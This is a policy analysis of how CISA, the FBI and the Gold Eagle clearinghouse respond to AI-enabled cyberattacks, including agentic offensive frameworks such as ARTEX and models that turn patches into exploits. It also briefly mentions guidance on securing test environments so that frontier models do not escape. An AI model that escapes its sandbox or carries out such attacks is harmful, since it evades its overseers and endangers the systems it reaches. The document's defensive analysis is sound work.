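| Binding Operational Directive | Federal information security law (44 U.S.C. 3553) | Federal civilian agencies | A risk to federal systems |
| Emergency directive | The same law | Federal civilian agencies | A known or reasonably suspected threat, flaw or incident that puts an agency in substantial danger |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | CISA's directives of 2021 and 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | A flaw with a CVE number, evidence that attackers have used it, and a way to deal with it |
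| Alerts and joint advisories | Homeland Security Act | Nobody | Something it considers worth warning about |
| Free scanning | Homeland Security Act; for agencies, a directive | Federal civilian agencies must take part | A request, if the organisation is not a federal agency |
| Direct notification | Homeland Security Act | Nobody | An exposed system or early signs of an attack, and someone to contact |
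| Administrative subpoena | Defence authorisation act for 2021 | The internet provider, which must identify its customer | A specific flaw in a system related to critical infrastructure, with an owner CISA can't identify |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) | The same act | Nobody | Companies willing to take part |

### Orders to federal agencies

Civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the Department of Agriculture must obey CISA's Binding Operational Directives (BODs). *BOD 26-04* (2026) lists the exceptions, which are national security systems and certain systems that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies run. The directives do not bind private companies, even those that operate power plants. A contractor that runs a system for an agency must follow the directive only if its contract says so, though CISA has told agencies to check whether their contracts need changing.

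BOD 26-04, which CISA issued on 10 June 2026, sets deadlines for agencies to repair flaws in software and equipment. They must fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most dangerous flaws within three calendar days, as Satter (2026) reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. One of CISA's reasons was that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on people who haven't installed it.

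The deadline for each flaw depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Can people reach the vulnerable system from outside the agency?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does exploiting it give the attacker total control of the system, rather than partial control?

The agency answers the question about exposure, and CISA publishes answers to the other three for every flaw with a CVE number. According to the security company Tenable, the directive sorts the 16 possible combinations of answers into five tiers. If a flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control, the agency has three days, whatever the other two answers are. It must also carry out "forensic triage", which means checking whether someone has already broken in. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and for the least dangerous flaws an agency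 can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the demanding schedule that CISA's triage guidance recommends. Within two hours of a new entry in the catalogue, an agency should work out whether the shortest deadline applies. Within 24 hours it should save evidence that would disappear when a computer is switched off, and then install the patch. By the end of the third day it should have a report on whether anyone got in.

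Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines. The law firm Wiley calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA has added them to the catalogue, or flaws that have no patch. Both gaps matter if AI models help attackers find or exploit flaws sooner. Still, CISA was already setting deadlines this short in the autumn. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one such order about PHP, a language that a large share of websites run on.

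CISA can also issue an emergency directive, which may require an agency to take any lawful action that protects its systems. CISA used one in December 2020 to make agencies disconnect SolarWinds software that Russian spies had tampered with, and another in September 2025 over flaws in Cisco firewalls. In both cases CISA could name the product and attackers were already using it to break in, but the law requires only a "reasonably suspected" threat.

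The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue dates from a November 2021 directive. CISA adds a flaw once there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it and clear guidance on how to address it. Many companies use the catalogue too, because it identifies the small share of published flaws that attackers use. But because CISA lists a flaw only after an attack, the catalogue can't include predictions about what a new model will make possible.

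### Advice and help for everyone else

Alerts and advisories are CISA's most flexible tool, though nobody has to follow them. The Homeland Security Act makes CISA a federal civilian contact point for sharing information about cyber risks, incidents and warnings with organisations inside and outside government. The Act doesn't require an attack or a named flaw, so CISA could already publish an alert about a particular open-weight model. CISA often writes advisories jointly with the FBI, the NSA and foreign agencies. These can draw on more evidence, but they probably take longer because every agency has to agree on the text.

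CISA also offers its orders to federal agencies as advice to other organisations. It "strongly encouraged" state and local governments and infrastructure operators to adopt the measures in BOD 26-04, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals. Wiley sees a risk that people will misread the deadlines as applying to every organisation. A small hospital that tried to meet them might well break something its patients depend on.

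CISA gives organisations more specific information through Cyber Hygiene, a free service that scans their internet-facing systems for known flaws and sends them regular reports. Federal agencies must give CISA access and confirm their list of exposed addresses every quarter, and other organisations can sign up. CISA scans networks from the outside, so it can find an unpatched website but not the weak internal passwords that an intruder would use next.

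Since 2023 CISA has also contacted organisations directly to prevent ransomware attacks. It warns some that they have an exposed flaw of a kind that ransomware gangs use. It warns others, often after a tip from a security researcher, that a gang seems to be inside their network already, so that they can act before the gang locks their files. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that David Stern, the driving force behind the ransomware notifications, has since left.

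Sometimes CISA can see a vulnerable machine on the internet, such as a controller at a water plant, but can't tell who owns it. The internet provider knows, but privacy law generally prevents it from telling the government voluntarily. Since 2021 CISA has been able to demand the customer's name with an administrative subpoena. To issue one, CISA must have found a "specific security vulnerability" in a system related to critical infrastructure, and each subpoena can cover no more than 20 systems. CISA must notify the owner within seven days of receiving the information, but the owner doesn't have to act on the notice.

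In the JCDC, which CISA launched in August 2021, officials share information and plan responses to threats with companies that provide cloud services, security software and communications. In January 2025 the JCDC published a playbook for sharing information about AI, but it mainly concerns flaws in AI systems and attacks on them, rather than attacks that people carry out with a model. In September 2026 CISA was setting up a new structure for working with industry, as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. The previous year, Homeland Security had abolished a council that companies used for confidential discussions with officials.

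### A model that turns patches into exploits

Suppose CAISI tells CISA that anyone can now download a model that turns a new patch into a working exploit within hours. Nobody has yet used the model in an attack. Attackers can already locate the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the repaired program with the old one, but writing an exploit from that comparison has usually taken skill and time. Epoch AI's October test with GLM-5.3 and Firefox suggests that the scenario is plausible.

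CISA couldn't add anything to the KEV catalogue that day, because there would be no evidence of exploitation. But the finding would be more useful to it than a general statement that the model is good at hacking. Software companies frequently publish security patches, most of them with a CVE number, so CISA could apply the finding to each new flaw as it appeared.

The quickest way to shorten agencies' deadlines may be to change the ratings that CISA already publishes. One of the four questions in BOD 26-04 is whether an attacker can automate every step of exploitation. For some flaws, the answer may be no mainly because a skilled person has to write the exploit. The new model would remove that obstacle, so CISA could change its answer to yes. According to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*, agencies can have three days to fix an exposed, automatable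 flaw that gives total control, even if it isn't in the catalogue. CISA might therefore be able to cut many deadlines to three days without a new directive. CISA doesn't seem to have used the ratings this way, and the change would be harder to justify for flaws that attackers can exploit only if a victim opens a file.

Even three days may be too long. If a company publishes a patch at 9 a.m. on Monday and an attacker has a working exploit by 3 p.m., an agency that takes the full 72 hours leaves its system open to attack for 66 hours. CISA also can't demand this speed too often, because BOD 26-04 is meant to let agencies put off less important repairs so that they can deal with the dangerous ones. If most new flaws become urgent, the ratings will no longer help agencies choose which to fix first.

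CISA could go further with an emergency directive, ordering agencies to install critical patches on exposed systems within 24 hours or take those systems offline until they are patched. It would have to argue that the model's existence is a reasonably suspected threat to an agency. That argument seems defensible if CAISI has shown the model's ability on software that agencies use. But the order would depart from CISA's practice of basing emergency directives on particular products, and a rushed patch can take down a service that the public needs. CISA might reasonably limit the order to a few types of equipment, such as firewalls and remote-access systems.

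For everyone else, CISA could publish an alert the same day. The most useful advice might concern old systems. A patch for a product's current version can reveal a flaw that older versions share, and versions the maker no longer supports will never get the patch. A hospital with such a system should disconnect it from the internet, or at least separate it from the rest of the network. CISA already requires federal agencies to phase out unsupported equipment at the edge of their networks, under a February 2026 directive. CISA would also have to decide whether to name the model. Naming it would help defenders judge the warning, but less well-informed criminals would learn what to download. If CAISI has already published its assessment, CISA has little reason to leave the name out.

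CISA could also change what it scans for first. Each time a company patched a widely used product, CISA could check enrolled organisations for the old version and contact those that still had it. It could start with hospitals and water utilities, where a break-in can endanger people. This would help in the first week after a patch, but only for organisations that have signed up or that CISA can identify. Subpoenas to identify the others would probably be too slow, since the exploit may exist before an internet provider responds.

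Through the JCDC, CISA could ask software companies to turn on automatic updates, publish fewer technical details at first, or warn customers before a major patch. Companies might agree to some of this, since their own customers are at risk. But withholding details would help less than it once did, because the model can work out the flaw from the patch.

CISA could do much less with other findings. Suppose CAISI had reported instead that the model was good at moving through a company's network after an initial break-in, as Kimi K3 was in UK AISI's tests. CISA would have no new flaws to rate and nothing in particular to scan for, so it couldn't tell organisations which machines to repair. It could repeat its years-old advice to divide up networks and limit what each account can reach, and that might persuade some managers to pay for work they had been putting off.

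### What CISA has done since June 2026

Section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 required CISA to issue directives and other guidance within 30 days, by 2 July. These had to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand programmes that provide AI-enabled defensive tools, and help agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to such tools. The section gives CISA no new powers, so its directives still bind only federal civilian agencies.

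CISA issued BOD 26-04 eight days after the order, and the directive clearly serves the aim of defending federal systems. But the bulletin announcing it doesn't mention the order (CISA, 2026), and CISA had probably started drafting the directive before the order came out. The bulletin describes the directive as a requirement for federal agencies and a source of "practical tools" for anyone else.

Progress on access to AI tools is harder to judge. In June, acting director Nick Andersen promised federal partners access to an AI platform by the end of the week, according to IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026). It isn't clear how many rural hospitals or local utilities have received anything similar. The order refers to giving them covered frontier models "where appropriate", and these are all closed models under the administration's framework. Small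 organisations can already download open-weight models, but many have nobody with the time or skill to use one for defence.

In October, a group of agencies led by CISA and the NSA published guidance on how AI developers should secure the isolated environments in which they test models, so that the models don't escape. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the guidance as voluntary and as the government's most detailed advice on the subject. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own server has no reason to follow it.

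CISA's most relevant publication so far is an alert dated 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). An agentic offensive framework is a program that lets a language model carry out attacks, much like the scaffolds the institutes use in their tests. The operator sets a goal, and the framework plans and carries out the steps, often against many targets at once. CISA names five: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. It reports responding to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

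The alert imposes no requirements, and CISA offers the information "as is". Much of the advice is familiar: putting fewer systems on the internet, installing patches promptly, using login methods that resist phishing, and dividing up the network. CISA explains that the frameworks use the same techniques against the same flaws as before, only faster and against more organisations. In advice more specific to automated attacks, CISA tells defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. It also advises them to decide in advance who may disconnect a system during an attack, so that nobody has to wait for permission.

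CISA doesn't identify the language models that attackers connected to these frameworks. The incidents may have involved open-weight models, hosted ones or both, so the alert can't show how much open weights contributed. If CISA knew that attackers preferred one open-weight model, CAISI could test that model with ARTEX instead of a simple scaffold, and the test would be closer to what defenders face.

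The ARTEX case shows how long a warning can take when agencies wait for incidents. ARTEX appeared in July 2026 as an open-source tool for testing networks with their owners' permission. The FBI traced malicious use to at least August but issued its first alert on 13 November, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). CISA's alert followed 17 days later. By then, ARTEX had been off the code-sharing site GitHub for more than seven weeks, but copies had kept spreading, as happens with published weights. One count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, 90 percent of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the number of attackers is unknown.

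Microsoft found that a Chinese state-aligned group using ARTEX tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud customers' systems. In several cases it went from choosing a target to privileged access in less than three hours. A three-day patch deadline doesn't help much against attacks this fast, particularly if the intruder signs in with a stolen password instead of exploiting a flaw. CISA's advice on logins and on making decisions in advance is probably more useful here than its power to set deadlines.

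### The FBI's warning of 5 December

The FBI issued a further warning on 5 December, titled "Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government and Private ...". CISA doesn't appear to have co-signed it, though the two agencies had published related advice a few days earlier. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports that the day after the date on CISA's alert, FBI director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, a six-step programme to help organisations prepare for attacks and report them quickly.

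Network teams can do more with the FBI's notice than with CISA's alert. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the notice lists 102 internet addresses and technical traces that ARTEX leaves behind. Defenders can block the addresses and search their records for the traces the same day, although attackers can switch to new addresses. The FBI also recommends automatic containment of suspected intrusions and human approval for payments. But the FBI had this information only because attacks had already taken place, and a test report on a newly released model contains no attackers' addresses.

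The FBI has come closer than CISA to describing uplift. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) quotes the FBI's view that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" carry out complex attacks on several targets at once. That view isn't a measurement, and it doesn't separate the framework's contribution from that of the model inside it. The publicly identified attackers include Chinese state-aligned groups, which already had plenty of expertise, so the main benefit to them was probably speed.

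Neither CISA nor the FBI has published the number of incidents. A CISA spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected, and CISA's alert doesn't distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI didn't identify any victims or announce any arrests. Companies that help victims of attacks told Reuters in late November that they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. That increase is consistent with a large effect from AI, but the companies' customers are not a representative sample, and the figures don't show what caused it.

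### The federal incident-reporting rule

CISA should get better figures once the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) takes full effect. The law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. If a company doesn't report, CISA will have the power to demand the information and then subpoena it. In its 2024 draft rule, CISA estimated that more than 300,000 organisations would have to comply.

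The reporting duties begin only when the final rule takes effect. The rule is overdue and has been under White House review since the start of October. Such reviews normally last up to 90 days, which would end on 30 December, but officials can extend them. Until the rule takes effect, CISA depends largely on what victims choose to tell it, except for federal agencies, which already have to report.

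The rule could improve capability warnings indirectly. Victims would have to describe the attackers' techniques as far as they know them, so CISA could see whether automated attacks were increasing and which sectors they hit. It could then compare the timing of any increase with the release dates of new open-weight models. The comparison would be rough, because victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used, and many models come out within weeks of one another.

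### Staff, money and leadership

CISA has to do all this with far fewer people. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, have left or lost their jobs since January 2025. In August 2026, Democrats in Congress asked GAO to find out how the losses had affected CISA's work, saying little was known about how it had replaced the lost expertise.

Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* described the effects in May 2026. According to its sources, the White House led the response to Anthropic's Mythos, and Andersen joined some early calls but had little influence. CISA didn't get access to Mythos at first, although other agencies did. Its chief AI officer had left the previous year and had not been replaced. One industry source said companies had trouble finding the right person at CISA to share threat information with. That would be a serious problem for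 capability warnings, which often depend on personal contacts.

CISA didn't respond to Axios's questions, and the article contains no official reply from the White House. An unnamed source familiar with President Trump's thinking said Trump associates CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Most of the other critics were former officials, a Democratic senator or unnamed people in industry, so the critics' side is covered more fully. According to the article, some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts. Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said CISA would normally help policymakers understand how threats were changing but now lacked the "bench strength".

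Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed soon after the article appeared, gave CISA the tasks in section 2(c) and a part in designing the benchmark for covered frontier models. The administration has since promised CISA more staff, too. But the Treasury leads Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, and CISA is one of several agencies it consults. Axios considered this a step down from CISA's central role in finding and warning about flaws.

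In late June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs. By September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Those recruits would replace about a quarter of the people who left, and filling all 600 jobs would replace about 60 percent. New staff also need time to build the contacts their predecessors had. Andersen agreed that CISA needed more people, but he put much of the blame for the country's weak defences on decades of bad decisions and outdated technology.

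For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October, the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by as much as $707 million and eliminating up to 766 full-time jobs, another quarter of the staff. CISA's budget in 2025 was a little under $3 billion. Congress sets the budget and doesn't have to accept the proposal. But the administration is hiring hundreds of people while asking for money to employ fewer, which makes it difficult to plan a larger warning service.

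CISA has had no permanent director during Trump's second term. His nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew, and Andersen was still acting director in November. That month, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) described Andersen's internal memo on the year's goals. He wants CISA to disrupt major threats, reduce weaknesses that many organisations share, and understand how failures in one part of the country's infrastructure could spread to others. In October, the agency began a yearlong review of its services, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A capability warning could fit any of these goals, but the services CISA would use to share it may change during the review.

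State and local governments have lost support as well. Until September 2025, CISA helped pay for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a non-profit service that gave thousands of them free warnings and monitoring. The centre now charges for membership. A county that can't afford it can still sign up for CISA's scans and email alerts, but it may have nobody to ask what an alert means for its own systems. CISA is urging such counties, among other organisations, to follow the patch deadlines in BOD 26-04.

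CISA can download open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 without a company's permission and could test them against copies of the software that agencies use. It would need suitable chips and staff who can run the tests, or help from CAISI, which is also small. Without early access to closed models like Mythos, however, CISA has to learn from others what open-weight models may be able to do in a few months, and it loses time it could spend preparing agencies and infrastructure operators.

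## Gold Eagle and the repair of software flaws

The most concrete response to a new model that is good at finding software flaws is to look for the flaws with a model at least as good and fix them before attackers find them. The US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse, in July 2026 to coordinate this work. It collects reports of flaws found with AI, checks and ranks them, and helps get the fixes to users. It seems to take only reports of individual flaws, so someone has to turn a warning about a model into a list of flaws before Gold Eagle can use it. Developers also fix flaws much more slowly than AI models find them.

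### Searching before attackers do

Defenders can search for software flaws early because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. A software company that checks its code with a closed model today may find flaws that criminals could find months later with a downloaded model. A senior official said at the launch that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would search for flaws as part of Gold Eagle, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

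Installing patches quickly is often not enough. The security company Mandiant found in March that patches came out an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). A hospital that installed every patch within an hour would still have been exposed for about a week on average. To close that gap, defenders have to find flaws sooner.

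Two searches with the same model won't find exactly the same flaws, because the results depend partly on chance. Suppose a program has 100 undiscovered flaws and a model has a 10 percent chance of finding each of them in one search. An attacker who searches the program once will find about ten. If the developers search 20 times first and fix everything they find, about 12 flaws remain, and the attacker's search will find about one. These numbers are invented, and the result holds only if the searches are independent and the developers fix what they find, which in practice is the hard part. An attacker whose model has different strengths might also find flaws that the developers' model misses every time.

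### Coordinated disclosure

Gold Eagle builds on an older practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers responsible for the software. If the finder can't reach the vendor, or the flaw affects many vendors, a coordinator can help. Everyone involved keeps the details secret for an agreed period, the embargo, while the vendor writes and tests a patch. The vendor then releases the patch, and the parties publish a description of the flaw so users know what to install and why.

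The embargo needs an end date, or a vendor could put off the repair forever. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, if a vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, the agency may publish the flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, even if there is no patch. It can also change the schedule, for instance if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

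CISA sometimes arranges for the details of a flaw to be withheld until users have had time to install the patch. This helps less once models can turn patches into exploits, because releasing the patch then effectively ends the embargo. For open-source software the embargo may end even earlier, because developers often make the fix in public before they release the new version.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the original CERT, is a long-standing coordinator. It is part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that the Pentagon sponsors. It worked by email for decades, and in 2020 it introduced VINCE, a website where finders, vendors and coordinators can work on the same case.

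### How Gold Eagle works

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. According to the Federal Register, the clearinghouse "coordinates and deconflicts scanning", which means it tries to prevent duplicate scans of the same software. It also has to discover and validate flaws, decide which repairs matter most, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

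The administration announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The White House (2026) said at launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws and used the government's "existing authorities and resources". So Gold Eagle can't order a vendor to write a patch or a hospital to install one.

The Treasury manages the clearinghouse, and CISA helps run it. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, also takes part. The White House didn't explain in detail which department does what or name the companies involved, though Anthropic has said it would participate.

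Gold Eagle does the initial sorting of reports, and a report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, according to the summary of CISA's 14 August fact sheet in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). The fact sheet supports the account in K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), which describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and sends selected ones to VINCE. Cybersecurity Dive gave a different account at the launch, describing VINCE as the core of Gold Eagle and saying that anyone could report a flaw through it.

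The arrangement changed again on 17 September, when CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026). Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a flaw has had to use the new system, though CERT/CC still takes reports through the old one. Gold Eagle's cases presumably go to VINCE-NT too. That would put more of the work on CISA, which is already short of staff.

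Validation means checking that a reported flaw is real. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have received a flood of AI-generated reports, and each false one can take hours to rule out. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could "convert AI noise into defensive signal" if the government ran it well. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, called the worry about false reports "probably a bit outdated", saying that organisations have become much better at sorting the output of models such as Mythos. Duplicate reports may be the more lasting problem. If 50 people run the same model on the same popular program, its developers may get many reports of the same flaw, and Gold Eagle could combine them into one.

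At the end of July, K&L Gates found no published guidance on how Gold Eagle ranks flaws. Gold Eagle may well use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, as CISA and CERT/CC already do. This method replaces a numerical score with questions much like those in BOD 26-04.

The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that, at the launch, officials were still building a system to send details of flaws to the people who need them without leaks. The experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive thought Gold Eagle could help most with distributing this information. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so it can tell developers what to fix first. Gold Eagle could also publicise patches that users have written for old program versions that developers no longer support.

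### Can it act on a warning about a model?

Gold Eagle doesn't appear to accept capability warnings. Section 2(d) mentions only software vulnerabilities, and CISA guidance quoted in Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle as a tool for "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, which is separate from Gold Eagle's intake, illustrates the information this kind of system collects. It has fields for the product, the version, a technical description of the flaw and the conditions an attacker needs. A finder can name the model in a field for tools and techniques, but there is nowhere to report that a model is good at finding flaws in firewalls generally.

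Carnegie Mellon researchers also helped build FLARE-AI, a platform for reporting flaws in AI systems themselves. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, it passes reports to developers and vendors. These reports could help if a product built on an open-weight model leaks its users' data. They do little about a criminal running his own copy of the model, because it already works as he wants.

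CAISI has no formal role in Gold Eagle, since section 2(d) mentions neither the centre nor NIST. It can presumably report flaws that its tests uncover, as anyone else can. It could do more by telling Gold Eagle which kinds of flaw a newly released open-weight model finds easily. Gold Eagle's engineers could then run that model on widely used software and prioritise the flaws it finds, since anyone with a copy could find them too. Flaws that only the best closed models can find could wait a little longer, though probably not more than a few months.

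No published rule seems to require Gold Eagle to do this, but the people involved could arrange it. The Treasury has to consult National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross about the clearinghouse, and he reportedly also helps manage CAISI. The arrangement would help only with findings about software flaws, because Gold Eagle would have nothing to send to a vendor about other findings.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

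Public records for 2026 listed more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

That low percentage still means about 1,400 exploited flaws out of 100,000. If the share was the same in 2025, when there were fewer than half as many flaws, the number that attackers exploit has also more than doubled. The figure includes only exploitation that somebody has noticed, and attackers may still exploit flaws from this autumn. But some of the other 98.6 percent may have gone unexploited because defenders patched them in time, which is the purpose of a programme like Gold Eagle.

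The figure does show why ranking matters. Nobody can tell in advance which 1,400 flaws attackers will use. If a ranking method marked 10,000 of the 100,000 as urgent and caught 80 percent of those that attackers go on to exploit, defenders who fixed only the urgent ones would do a tenth of the work and prevent attacks through 1,120 flaws. They would still be open to attack through the other 280. AI could also make such a method less accurate by making exploits easier to write, because attackers may start using flaws that were previously not worth the effort.

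Repair is far behind in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws in the ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). The fixed flaws make up about 4 percent of the 5,083.

The other 96 percent may include flaws reported only days ago and flaws whose patches are nearly ready or already out but not shown in the ledger. The count also gives each flaw the same weight, so it doesn't show whether developers fixed the most dangerous ones first. And a flaw can count as fixed once a patch exists, even if most users haven't installed it. WannaCry, for example, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

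The ledger covers one company's programme, so it provides no direct evidence about Gold Eagle. Neither the launch statement nor Jamison's account of the August fact sheet gives figures for reports received or flaws fixed. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive still found it unclear how much value Gold Eagle would create. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline straight away, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". A useful baseline might include the median time from report to patch, and how many users have installed the patch a month later. The number of reports received would be less useful, because it would mostly measure how much AI models had been used to look for flaws.

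Sending developers a tested patch along with the report may be the best way to speed up repairs. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would have a team of industry and government engineers to "triage, prioritize, and fix" flaws. If the team is large, it could matter more than the intake system. Developers would still have to check the patches, since a bad one can break every program that depends on their software.

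Too few people are also available to handle reports before they reach the developer. Moussouris said in August that CERT/CC couldn't afford enough analysts for a programme of this size, and that reports could wait weeks or months. VINCE-NT automates part of publishing advisories, but somebody still has to persuade a reluctant vendor to fix the flaw.

### A store of unpatched flaws

A database of serious, unfixed flaws would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service. Moussouris called it "a juicy target for adversaries", since one break-in could replace more than a thousand separate attacks on software projects and companies. The Treasury's own security record adds to the concern. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some systems offline in late November after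 an intruder got into part of them. No public evidence connects that breach with Gold Eagle. The CIA and FBI have also had recent breaches, so moving the database to another agency wouldn't necessarily make it safe.

CERT/CC has kept unpublished flaws for decades, and any coordinator has to hold some. The danger of holding them depends largely on how many there are and how long they stay unpatched. Gold Eagle could limit the damage from a theft by storing technical details separately from the list of affected products and giving each vendor access only to its own cases. When a downloaded model can find the same flaw in an afternoon, secrecy offers less protection, and slow repair is probably a bigger risk than a stolen database. A theft would be much more serious if it exposed flaws that only the best closed models can find, because it would give attackers months of progress at once.

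Intelligence agencies may also want to keep some flaws for their own use. The NSA, which Treasury has to consult about Gold Eagle, defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones. The usual example of the risk in keeping flaws secret is WannaCry, which spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly used for years before someone stole and published its tools.

The government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the benefits of each. According to CISA's programme page, reports that CISA collects under its disclosure policy are exempt, so other agencies can't vote to hold them back. That should reassure a researcher who reports through VINCE-NT. The exemption may not cover a flaw that reaches the Treasury first, or that government engineers find with Mythos while working for Gold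 Eagle, because CISA may not have "collected" it. The administration could settle this by publicly extending the exemption to every flaw Gold Eagle receives or finds.

Capable open-weight models also weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. An agency that keeps a flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it soon, which becomes less likely each time a better model is released openly. If CAISI reports that a new model finds a certain type of flaw, the government would have good reason to review any flaws of that type it is keeping secret.

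### Voluntary reports and the Treasury's role

Gold Eagle can coordinate only the people who choose to take part. Other researchers will keep scanning whatever they like, and most will report to the vendor first. Lorenc expects them to use Gold Eagle only when a flaw "needs national coordination". This seems a reasonable division of labour, since a vendor that responds quickly doesn't need a government intermediary, but it means that only a small share of flaws will be reported to Gold Eagle. Moussouris thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

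Several private programmes do similar work, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, argued that the private sector was doing well and that the government did not need to step in. But private programmes probably know less than the government about which flaws interest foreign governments, and they may not reach small water utilities. Lorenc hopes the programmes will agree on whom to tell about each flaw and in what order.

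Companies also worry about legal trouble. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that banks that submit flaws could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection, but it may soon lapse again. A senior official said in July that without the law Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". The law firm K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government. CISA's move to its own system may make it easier to argue that it does, at least for reports that go directly to VINCE-NT.

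Individual researchers have a different kind of protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the main federal computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting, and any administration can change it.

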